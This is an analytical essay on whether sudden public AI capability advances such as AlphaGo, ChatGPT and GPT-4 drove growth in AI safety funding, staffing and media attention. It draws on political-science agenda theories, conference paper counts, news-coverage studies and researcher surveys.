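# Did Sudden Advances in AI Capability Make the AI Safety Field Grow?

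## What counts as a capability shock and as growth in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether somebody misuses a system or the system itself goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Some researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it reaches an answer (interpretability). Others attack models on purpose to find requests that get past the safeguards (red-teaming), train models to act as people intend (alignment), or test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Policy specialists write about laws, company rules and treaties. People in the field work at nonprofits such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, and at university groups such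 as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Others work on safety teams at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since 2023, governments have also run AI safety institutes, and the best known is the UK's AI Security Institute.

The AI safety field grew from a handful of people in the early 2010s to more than a thousand by 2025. Over the same years, AI companies several times showed the public a system that did something few people had expected so soon. These surprises may have caused the growth, but testing that requires more precise definitions of both. A Go match, a car crash and a best-selling book can all surprise people about AI, and the measured growth of safety research can differ fivefold depending on which papers one includes.

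### Capability shocks

A capability shock is a public demonstration or release that makes many people sharply raise their estimate of what AI can do.

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, is the clearest early case. Silver and Hassabis wrote in *AlphaGo* (2016) that experts had expected it to take at least ten more years for a computer to beat an elite professional. At a press conference the day before, Hassabis said five or ten years, according to Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*. Developers have a reason to overstate their achievements, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, also gives ten years for grandmaster-level play and says the result surprised both researchers and the public.

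| Date | Event | What people saw |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind announces AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui | A program had beaten the European Go champion 5–0 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo plays Lee Sedol in Seoul | The program beat one of the strongest players in the world 4–1, on a livestream |
| Mid-2020 | GPT-3 | A language model did new tasks after reading a few examples, with no retraining |
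| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone could converse with a language model, free of charge |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | A model did as well as strong human candidates on professional exams |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | A Chinese company gave away a reasoning model close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | A model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser |

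These are the dates on which the public found out, and insiders often knew earlier. Fan Hui lost in October 2015, three months before the announcement. OpenAI (2022) wrote when it launched ChatGPT that the underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of Mythos Preview, reports that partner companies had already used the model for several weeks. So if a lab hired safety staff in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT launched, its managers may still have been reacting to much the same technology.

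The events also differ in kind. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as its earlier InstructGPT, apart from small changes in data collection, so much of the shock came from people being able to use it in a free chat window instead of a developer's tool. DeepSeek R1 was surprising largely because of who had built it, since o1 had shown similar abilities months before. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so most people learned of its abilities from Anthropic's own account and from the security fixes that followed, such as one for a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

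The list reflects some hindsight. OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 in 2020 and o1 in 2024 all impressed specialists, and one could argue for including any of them. Choosing events because the safety field grew afterwards would make shocks look powerful even if they weren't. A fair test also has to include the impressive releases that most people have forgotten, and whether the field grew after them.

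### Incidents, books and slow improvement

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, uses the phrase "alleged harm or near harm event". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) illustrates near harm with one of the database's early entries, about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Such an incident can raise alarm about AI while lowering people's estimate of what it can do.

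Some cases are harder to classify than that example. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separately defines a "hazard" as the development or use of an AI system that could plausibly lead to an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the definitions of both "incident" and "hazard". Mythos Preview arguably met the definition of a hazard on the day Anthropic announced it. It still counts as a capability shock because a display of skill, rather than an injury or near miss, changed people's minds.

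Yearly incident counts are poorly suited to testing whether incidents or capability shocks better predict the field's growth. The OECD's monitor identifies incidents from clusters of news articles, so if a shock makes journalists more interested in AI, recorded incidents can rise even when AI systems do no more harm than before. Repositories with different definitions may also capture different types of events, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out.

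Books and open letters persuade by argument. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) convinced readers that advanced AI might be dangerous without demonstrating a new capability, and because it came out before AlphaGo, it is a rival explanation for growth in 2016. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 is harder to classify because it appeared about a week after GPT-4 and was prompted by it. Treating the letter as an entirely separate cause would understate the effect of GPT-4, though the letter may well have moved people who would have been indifferent to GPT-4 alone.

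The remaining case is gradual improvement, which experts tend to notice before the public does. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. Other developers had already gone from 1.5 billion parameters to 8, 11 and 17 billion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, an earlier model had scored 55 without task-specific training, and GPT-3 scored 85 after seeing a few examples. A researcher who followed these results could revise their expectations a little with each paper, while someone who first heard of language models from a newspaper in 2020 had to revise theirs all at once.

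The same progress can therefore be a trend to one audience and a shock to another, and some progress never produces a shock. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of coding task AI agents could reliably complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need, rose gradually from under 10 minutes to about half an hour over roughly a year. If the people who run safety funds and nonprofits follow the research closely, they are likely to react less to public shocks than newspapers or ministers do.

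### Funding, staff and attention

Growth here means more funding for safety work, more staff doing it, and more attention to the subject from the press, the public and officials. These change at different speeds. News coverage can double in a week, while a new institute may need a year or two before its researchers start work.

The main mistake to avoid in measuring funding is confusing commitments, which are money promised, with disbursements, which are money paid out in a given year. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. A funding total for April 2026 would therefore include up to $104 million from the project if it counted commitments, but only $4 million if it counted disbursements. The credits are also for Anthropic's own product, so their cost to the company may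 differ from their stated value. Under a strict definition, the project's repair of ordinary software might not count as AI safety.

Even when everyone agrees on the size of a grant, the funding trend depends on whether the grant is counted when it is promised or when it is paid. Suppose a foundation promises a nonprofit $30 million in December 2022, payable in three equal annual parts from 2023. A table of commitments shows $30 million in 2022 and nothing the next year, which makes the response to ChatGPT look brief, while a table of payments shows $10 million a year from 2023 to 2025, which makes it look durable.

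Staff counts usually use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among several people. The easy method is to list the organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety and add up their employees. This misses people who do relevant work without calling it safety, such as a professor who studies how language models fail under attack. Counting all relevant researchers would include the professor, but it requires guessing what share of a large institute's time is relevant. Relying on self-description can also overstate growth after a shock, because "AI safety" may then attract money and prestige, and people may relabel what they were already doing.

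We can see how much the definition of AI safety matters by applying several definitions to the same set of published papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their safety category covers only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put discrimination, privacy and similar harms under ethics. Adding the two categories gives a rough count of papers on all AI harms.

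| What one counts | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |
| Safety and ethics papers | 352 | 2,495 | 7-fold |
| Narrow safety, share of all accepted papers | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13-fold |
| Safety and ethics, share of all accepted papers | 5.1% | 12.4% | 2.4-fold |

An even narrower definition would count only the 28 safety papers, from all six years, that deal mainly with deception by models, control of untrusted models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. These topics are the closest to the catastrophes that critics and advocates argue about. The count surely understates the field's effort, because the conference data leave out workshops, preprints and company reports, where a good deal of such work appears. The classification is also uncertain for borderline papers. A second language model agreed with the first 85% of the time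 on whether safety or ethics was a real aim of a paper or only a side note, and much of that agreement could arise by chance.

Other researchers define AI safety differently, and the differences are large. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, include robustness and explainability; when Silva and Oduro matched the two datasets, only 27.3% of the papers in that broader safety class were also in their own. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts research on making AI systems do their intended job with few bad side effects in real use. This includes work on biased credit scoring and self-driving cars but excludes most work on public policy, and ETO says that no accepted standard exists. Definitions also change over time. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental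 effects, and the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. A count based on each edition's scope would show the field shrinking even if no one had changed jobs.

None of these definitions is the single correct one, but measuring growth requires using the same definition before and after the shock.

### Four questions for the evidence

For each body of evidence, the questions are whether growth followed the shock, how large the growth was, what else could explain it, and whether it lasted.

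It is often hard to establish whether growth came before or after a capability shock. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so an annual total for 2022 covers eleven months before the release and one month after it. GPT-4 followed within four months, and yearly figures cannot separate the two releases. Monthly data help with news coverage, which changes at once, but much less with grants and conference papers, because review takes months.

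The size of any growth should be judged against counterfactual growth, the growth that would have happened without the event. The conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. If narrow safety work had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 99 such papers in 2025 instead of 1,282. This comparison accounts for the expansion of the conferences, but not for a donor who became richer, a persuasive book, a general boom in AI hiring, or a founder who had drawn up plans before the shock. Assessing those factors requires other evidence, such as dated grant proposals and founders' accounts from the time.

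A rise after a shock can take three shapes, depending on whether and how it lasts. After a pulse, the field returns to its earlier trend. A level shift leaves the field larger than it would have been, but growing at its old rate. A slope change alters the growth rate itself. The invented figures below illustrate these shapes for a field of 100 people that would have grown by 25% a year without the shock, which comes just after year 0.

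| Year | No shock | Pulse | Level shift | Slope change (40% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 160 | 160 | 140 |
| 2 | 156 | 156 | 200 | 196 |
| 3 | 195 | 195 | 250 | 274 |
| 4 | 244 | 244 | 313 | 384 |

After one year, a pulse and a level shift are indistinguishable, and a slope change looks like the weakest of the three responses, even though it eventually matters most. The data cover a decade after AlphaGo, four years after ChatGPT, and eight months after Mythos Preview, which is too short to fill in the row for year 1.

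## Theories of how sudden events change attention and budgets

Political scientists have long studied how riots, oil spills and wars push a problem up the public agenda, and four of their theories are relevant to AI safety. In all four, attention can rise quickly and fade, but the theories differ on what happens to budgets and organisations afterwards.

### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public interest in most domestic problems follows five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle:

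1. Before the public notices, the problem exists and some experts are already alarmed.
2. Dramatic events then alarm the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem fairly soon.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal and require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the present arrangements.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue usually takes over.
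5. The problem settles into a long period of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs wrote that institutions and programmes created during the enthusiasm "almost always persist", and that the problem keeps a higher average level of attention and effort than before it was discovered. In the terms of the previous section, attention is mostly a pulse, while institutions undergo a level shift. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a US anti-poverty agency that was still running after poverty had faded as a central issue, though with far too little money to reduce poverty decisively. But Congress replaced the agency in 1975, and its successor closed in 1981, although programmes such as Head Start survived in other departments.

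Downs expected the issue-attention cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many people or powerful ones, and are not exciting in themselves. AI risk arguably meets the first two conditions but not the third, because companies keep releasing surprising new models. Public interest in AI risk may therefore revive more often than interest in poverty did.

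The stages of Downs's cycle are easy to see in almost any rise and fall. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (Ahmed, 2026) found 32 newspaper headlines about measles in Bangladesh in March 2026, 160 in April, 172 in May and 32 in June, and matched this pattern to the cycle. But the headlines came from the Internet Archive, which had captured only part of June's coverage, so some of the fall is due to missing data. A count of AI safety grants could show the same false decline if funders are slow to publish their most recent grants.

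### Windows, focusing events and punctuations

John Kingdon's 1984 theory of policy windows explains why attention to a problem often leads to no major policy change. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes the theory's three "streams": problems competing for attention, solutions that specialists develop, and the political motives of people in power. Major change requires all three to come together during a short window of opportunity, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Because attention usually moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, advocates prepare proposals in advance and wait for a problem that fits them.

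Kingdon's theory implies that money released by a shock will go to proposals that already existed, and that ideas that miss the window will get little once attention falls. So if a founder drew up plans for a safety organisation in 2021 and raised the money in 2023, the earlier plans don't rule out ChatGPT as a cause. The theory is mainly about adoption, so it gives less guidance on how long a new programme lasts. Another weakness is that it can explain any outcome after the fact. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, acknowledges that scholars have applied the theory's concepts loosely and defined them inconsistently.

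Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event", which Thomas Birkland later defined precisely enough to measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, uses his definition: a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. Capability shocks fit this definition only in part. AlphaGo's victory was sudden and public, but it revealed a danger only to people who already worried about where such programs might lead. Mythos Preview revealed a more obvious danger, but one spread across software users everywhere, and partner companies knew of it weeks before the public. Events outside the definition can still matter. *During Disaster* concludes that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing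 event, since experts had expected a pandemic and it unfolded slowly, yet it had a profound effect on news coverage and on Congress.

Birkland is more optimistic than Downs about what an event can change, but only under some conditions. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the US prevents and responds to spills. School shootings get just as much attention but seldom change policy, because the two sides promote rival accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also note that many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing institutions, and that policy windows usually open because of accumulated experience rather than a single event. For AI safety, this implies that established organisations would get larger budgets, and that the response to ChatGPT may partly reflect what people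 had already learned from GPT-3.

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) applies a looser idea of a focusing event to the launch of ChatGPT, using 3.8 million tweets from the first two months. Discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined late, while early enthusiasts largely kept their views. A safety field could likewise grow by attracting newcomers, without persuading anyone who had dismissed it. The tweets measure opinions of ChatGPT, though, and someone who feared for a writing job did not necessarily support safety research.

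The fourth theory, punctuated equilibrium, takes its name from evolutionary biology. Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* describes American policy as mostly stable, with occasional dramatic changes such as the creation of Medicare in 1965. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* adds that the same institutions produce both the small changes and the large ones. A small group of specialists usually manages a policy out of public view. When attention spreads, new people and institutions become involved and the policy can change sharply. After attention falls, budgets should return to small yearly changes from the new level.

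*Why are policy agendas punctuated*, by Walgrave and Vliegenthart, discusses two mechanisms behind the jumps, both of which make causes harder to identify. One is friction, in which rules and procedures hold back change until the pressure is strong enough to overcome them. Pressure from several AI releases could therefore build up for years and produce visible growth only after the last one, and observers would give that release too much credit. The other is a cascade, in which people imitate each other in rapidly growing numbers. If one large foundation enters AI safety and ten smaller ones follow, total growth is a poor measure of how much the shock itself persuaded anyone.

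### Do the institutions survive?

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's ideas on the US federal government. It recorded 2,071 organisational changes between March 1933 and July 1982 and classified each as the founding of a new body, the replacement of one body by another, or the abolition of a body without replacement.

Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and activity afterwards did not fall back to its earlier level. In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood compared the periods before and after a peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. This supports Downs, but two of the five areas make the evidence weaker than the figure suggests. In their own data, education was still rising in the 1970s, so it had not yet passed its peak. For defence, the period before the peak was the peacetime 1930s, while the period after included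 the Korean War and much of the Cold War, which gave defence organisations plenty to do whether or not institutions tend to persist.

Their counts come to 786 foundings, 973 replacements and, by subtraction, 312 abolitions. Replacement was about three times as common as abolition. But we can't calculate a survival rate from these numbers, because the study did not follow individual organisations and recorded no event for a body that continued unchanged. Environmental policy, the subject of Downs's essay, looks worse than average, with 15 foundings, 7 replacements and 11 abolitions, all 11 of them after 1969. These numbers are small, though, and a minor commission counts as much as the Environmental Protection Agency, which survived.

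A safety institute may keep doing the same work after a government renames or merges it, or stop that work without changing its name, so it is useful to track what institutes do as well as what they are called.

Peters and Hogwood also compared organisational change with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, in the next decade in four, and earlier in one. Foundings of new organisations, counted alone, peaked in the decade before public concern did in three of the twelve areas. This suggests that officials sometimes act before public concern peaks, and public alarm cannot have caused all of the new organisations.

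### From a shock to money and staff

These theories mostly explain how governments act. AI safety has depended heavily on private donors and on people willing to change careers, so using the theories to explain its growth takes some extra steps.

The first theory is that people revise their forecasts. Suppose a funder sees a 10% chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will exist within ten years. A new model then appears, and the funder thinks this is three times as likely to happen in a world where such AI is less than ten years away as in one where it isn't. The odds move from 1:9 to 3:9, so the probability rises to 25%. An insider who already expected the model would hardly change their estimate.

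Expecting dangerous AI sooner can make early spending more valuable. Suppose a foundation wants to spend $90 million evenly before dangerous AI arrives. It would spend $3 million a year if it expected 30 years, but $9 million a year if it expected ten. Its annual spending would triple even though it had no more money, so some growth after a shock may be spending moved forward from later years. A shorter forecast can also reduce funding, since a funder might abandon a research programme that needs 20 years to produce anything useful.

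New money pays for jobs, while the shock makes those jobs seem more urgent and perhaps more respectable. Both are necessary, because enthusiastic recruits need salaries, and a well-funded organisation may not find enough people who can do the work. Downs described strong public pressure on American leaders to claim that every problem can be solved. A minister can respond to such pressure by announcing a new institute long before anyone can judge its results. Politicians can act because voters have revised their forecasts, even if they have not revised their own. The shock can also persuade politicians to spend on a national AI industry, especially if they see a race with other countries.

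Each step takes time. The delays below are rough estimates from the usual length of hiring, grant reviews and budget rounds.

| Step | Likely delay after the shock | Where it first appears |
|---|---|---|
| People revise forecasts | Days to months; insiders may do so before the release | Surveys, forecasts, news |
| Funders increase spending | 3 to 12 months | Grant commitments, then payments |
| Recruits change careers | Months for a new job, 1 to 2 years with retraining, 5 or more for a doctorate | Staff lists, later papers |
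| Politicians act | Weeks for a speech, 6 to 18 months for a budget, often another year for hiring | Government records |

If growth appears very soon after a sudden advance, that is evidence that the advance did not cause it. A large grant announced two weeks after ChatGPT's release, for example, was almost certainly proposed before the release. Other effects take years to appear. Someone who started a doctorate after reading about GPT-4 in 2023 may finish in 2028 or later, and by then it will be hard to separate GPT-4's influence from that of several other releases.

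### What else could explain the growth

The simplest rival explanation is that AI safety was already growing and would have kept growing anyway. People can easily mistake compound growth for a response to events. Even without a shock, the 100-person field in the previous section's example adds 25 people in its first year and 61 in its fifth, so its graph is steeper after almost any date than before it.

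Donors may also have become richer. A funder whose company shares triple in value can give more to AI safety without having changed any belief about AI. The best check is to compare the funder's AI safety grants with its other grants. If grants for malaria prevention and animal welfare rose at the same rate, wealth is the more likely cause. A growing share for AI safety suggests that the funder's priorities changed, though it doesn't show why they changed.

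The effects of books and advocacy are harder to separate from those of shocks because both often influence the same decision. A donor may read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, watch AlphaGo win in 2016 and make a first grant in 2017. If the book gave the donor the argument for funding AI safety and the match made it seem urgent, neither would have been enough alone, and there is no good way to say what percentage of the grant each caused. Researchers can look for growth after the book but before the match, since AlphaGo's win could not have caused it.

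A common cause may have driven both capability and safety spending. Cheaper computing and heavy investment allow a frontier lab to train a stronger model and hire more safety staff. The two would rise together even if the model had not impressed anyone on the safety team. Better models also give safety researchers more to study. The useful measure here is safety staff as a share of all staff, because ordinary company growth could explain a constant share but not a rising one. Concern about AI risk can also contribute to capability advances, since people who entered the field because of that concern have gone on to found companies that build frontier models.

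### Testing for a break in the trend

Interrupted time series is the standard statistical method for asking whether an event changed a trend. The analyst fits this equation to the data:

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t)

Y(t) is the quantity being studied at time t, such as grants paid in a given year, and T is the time of the event. D(t) equals 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. The analyst estimates the other four numbers: a is the level at time 0, b is the change per year before the event, c is the immediate jump at T, and d is the change in the yearly growth after T. Without the event, the equation would give a + b·t, so the estimated effect in any later year is c + d·(t − T).

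Grants to a hypothetical field start at $10 million in year 0 and grow by $2 million a year, so a = 10 and b = 2. A shock comes in year 5, so T = 5. All the versions below are identical through year 4, when grants reach $18 million.

| Year | No shock | Pulse | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 32 | 32 | 20 |
| 6 | 22 | 22 | 34 | 25 |
| 7 | 24 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 8 | 26 | 26 | 38 | 35 |
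| 9 | 28 | 28 | 40 | 40 |

In the level shift, c = 12 and d = 0. In the slope change, c = 0 and d = 3, so the effect in year 9 is 3 × 4 = 12. Both series reach $40 million in year 9, so someone who compared only year 4 with year 9 could not tell them apart. In year 10, the level shift would give $42 million and the slope change $45 million.

The pulse is harder to handle because the equation has no term for a one-year effect. The shock added $12 million in year 5 and nothing afterwards, but fitting the equation by least squares gives c = 7.2 and d = −2.4, which implies that the shock cost the field $2.4 million in year 9 (7.2 − 2.4 × 4 = −2.4). Adding a term that equals 1 only in the year of the shock fixes this, but the analyst then has a fifth number to estimate.

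AI safety has too few annual figures to estimate both c and d. The first full year after ChatGPT was 2023, and DeepSeek R1 followed in January 2025, so only two annual totals, 2023 and 2024, fall between the two events. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so there would be no way to judge the error in the fit. One unusually large grant could produce the whole result. Multi-year grants also make the two totals less independent, because each year's payments partly reflect decisions made in earlier years.

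Overlapping shocks add to the difficulty. Giving AlphaGo, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, DeepSeek R1 and Mythos Preview their own c and d would require 14 estimates, including a and b, but there are only 13 annual totals from 2014 to 2026, and the last is incomplete. Combining ChatGPT and GPT-4, which annual totals cannot separate, still leaves 12 estimates in total. Using the logarithm of Y(t) also helps, because it turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. Otherwise, ordinary compound growth can appear as a positive d.

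The last problem is the lack of an untreated comparison group, which more data would not solve. A study of a new traffic law can compare the country that passed it with a similar one that did not. ChatGPT was news almost everywhere at once, so there is no comparable AI safety field that was not exposed to it. The nearest substitute is another cause with the same donors, such as pandemic preparedness, which would help account for changes in the donors' wealth. But a shock to AI can affect that cause too. If a foundation moves $5 million from pandemic preparedness to AI safety, the difference in funding between the two changes by $10 million, so the comparison shows an effect twice the real increase.

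## News counts, web searches and opinion surveys

If sudden advances in AI capability matter, their effect should be easiest to find in data on attention. Annual grant totals give too few data points to test for a break in the trend, but researchers can count news articles by the day and pollsters can repeat a question within months. Attention to AI rose a lot after ChatGPT's release, but much of the increase concerned the product itself, fraud or jobs, and little of it concerned the catastrophes that many AI safety researchers work to prevent.

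### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. Eight of the sites were American, five British and five Indian, and the articles ran from six months before ChatGPT's launch to six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. (The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, which these averages don't support.)

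The sixfold estimate may still be too high. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and one of their three search terms was "ChatGPT", which could add articles only to the later period. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample came from before ChatGPT's launch, which may be due as much to the search engine as to what Fox News published. But the rise is too big for these problems to explain all of it, and articles that did not mention ChatGPT also became more common. At most outlets, between 50% and 75% of the later articles mentioned it. That leaves very roughly 210 to 420 articles a month that did not, compared with 132 a month on all AI topics before the launch.

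Ryazanov and colleagues studied how the coverage changed using frame semantics, which treats a sentence as describing a type of situation (a frame) with set roles. In "teachers warn parents about AI", the verb signals the Warning frame, the teachers are the speakers and AI is the topic. A language program labelled the frames in 49,120 sentences about AI, and the researchers picked out the frames related to danger, including crime, weapons and deception.

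The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Later articles also mentioned AI more often, which gave each one more chances to contain such a frame, but danger frames also rose as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%. The Warning frame became three times as common. The number of articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 to about 377 a month. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the number would still have risen to about 317, so more than four-fifths of the increase came from journalists writing more articles about AI.

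The kind of danger described in news coverage changed more than the amount. Two people read 200 sentences with danger frames from each period and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, was helping against it, or neither. The first reader judged AI to be the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the second in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the rise came from specific abuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Vague references to the "risks" or "dangers" of AI roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the later sentences. Some of the journalists who wrote these may have meant loss of control, but there is no way to tell from the counts.

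### Which risks got the attention

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) compared coverage of everyday and catastrophic risks more directly in *Setting the AI Agenda*. They searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, meaning concrete present problems such as biased facial recognition, and 11 as about long-term risks, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. The other 32 did not make risk a central argument.

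All three groups grew faster after ChatGPT's launch. Articles on short-term risk grew most, and those on long-term risk grew more modestly. The paper shows this as a graph of running totals, without counts for before and after the launch, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Only one person classified each article, so nobody checked how often two readers would agree on which risks count as "short-term".

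With so few articles, individual writers matter a lot. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term articles, and one mathematician wrote four. No computer scientist or politician wrote any, although politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles and raised short-term risks in three of them. So a Swedish reader who came across the idea of AI catastrophe on an opinion page in 2023 probably got it from a handful of professors. At least one of them, Olle Häggström, had been a leading voice on AI in Sweden and abroad.

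*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a much larger sample of 31,252 articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into seven categories. Among the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.0% covered failures, limitations and dangerous capabilities of AI systems. The last figure was one of the highest for that category among the six countries.

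If that 20% held for the whole sample, about 8% of all the AI articles would have covered the category closest to technical AI safety. That estimate is generous, because the category includes chatbots that merely work badly. But it leaves out articles on malicious use, and some of those covered safety problems such as cyberattacks and weapons. Within the category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about weak safeguards and unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction and loss of control. Allaham and colleagues pooled nearly three years of coverage, so their figures describe the mix of topics and not how it changed after any one release.

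### The models or the letters?

Two public statements in the spring of 2023 brought catastrophic risk to a mass audience. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published one of them, the pause letter, on 22 March. The letter called for a six-month pause in training, and for a government moratorium if the labs would not stop by themselves. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

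On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. They had not all signed the earlier pause letter, which asked AI labs to suspend some of their work.

Total coverage clearly began rising after model releases, before the public warnings about AI risk. In Ryazanov and colleagues' data, articles became more frequent around the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, 16 weeks before the pause letter. The extinction statement can't explain much of their result either, because their data end on 31 May 2023, the day after its release.

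The tone of the coverage is harder to attribute to a particular event. News stories about a widely signed letter on danger would contain the kind of sentence that the program labels as a Warning. Ryazanov and colleagues compared only the six months before ChatGPT with the six months after, so the threefold rise in the Warning frame includes the reaction to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letter. Weekly figures could separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the letter, but they could hardly do the same for GPT-4, because it and the letter were only eight days apart.

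Bruinsma and colleagues write that much media attention turned to long-term risk after the pause letter, and they cite essays by Ezra Klein, Yuval Noah Harari and Eliezer Yudkowsky. But Klein's essay appeared in the New York Times on 12 March, ten days before the letter and two days before GPT-4's release. One of the Swedish articles, which accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared on 18 February. So some writers were already warning of catastrophe, either in response to ChatGPT or because they had held the view for years and now found editors willing to print it.

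The sceptics who joined the Twitter discussion of ChatGPT late also did so before any letter was published. Rauchfleisch and colleagues, whose data end on 1 February 2023, found that these sceptics were disproportionately people whose jobs depended on writing, while programmers and mathematicians tended to post earlier and more favourably. This suggests that people can turn against a new AI product without prompting from safety advocates, though mostly for reasons that differ from the advocates'.

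The letters probably did more to direct attention than to create it. The pause letter also drew attention to its critics, including Timnit Gebru and other researchers at the DAIR Institute, who argued that present harms such as bias deserved the attention instead. Coverage of both sides would have added to a count of articles on AI risk without making readers more likely to support AI safety.

### What AI researchers expected

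AI researchers are a useful group to survey because many safety staff come from that group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It mostly repeated the questions of a 2022 survey. AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that runs the series, notes that the 2022 survey took place fourteen months earlier, and so before ChatGPT was released.

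The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three dates, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. In the 2022 survey, the average curve reached 50% in 2060, and in the 2023 survey it reached 50% in 2047. The 50% date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, even though GPT-3 came out during that time.

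That contrast makes ChatGPT and GPT-4 look important, but several other things could have moved the date:

- The sample changed. The 2022 survey went to authors at two conferences, and the 2023 survey to authors at five conferences and a journal. Where Grace and colleagues checked, authors from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest, so this probably explains little.
- Only 15% of those contacted replied in 2023. People who had become excited or worried about AI may have been more willing to answer, although the invitation described the subject vaguely and the researchers found no sign of a large bias.
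- The fourteen months also included Google's Bard, the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude, both open letters and the first moves towards regulation. Researchers read the news as well, and some may have adjusted to what colleagues were saying.

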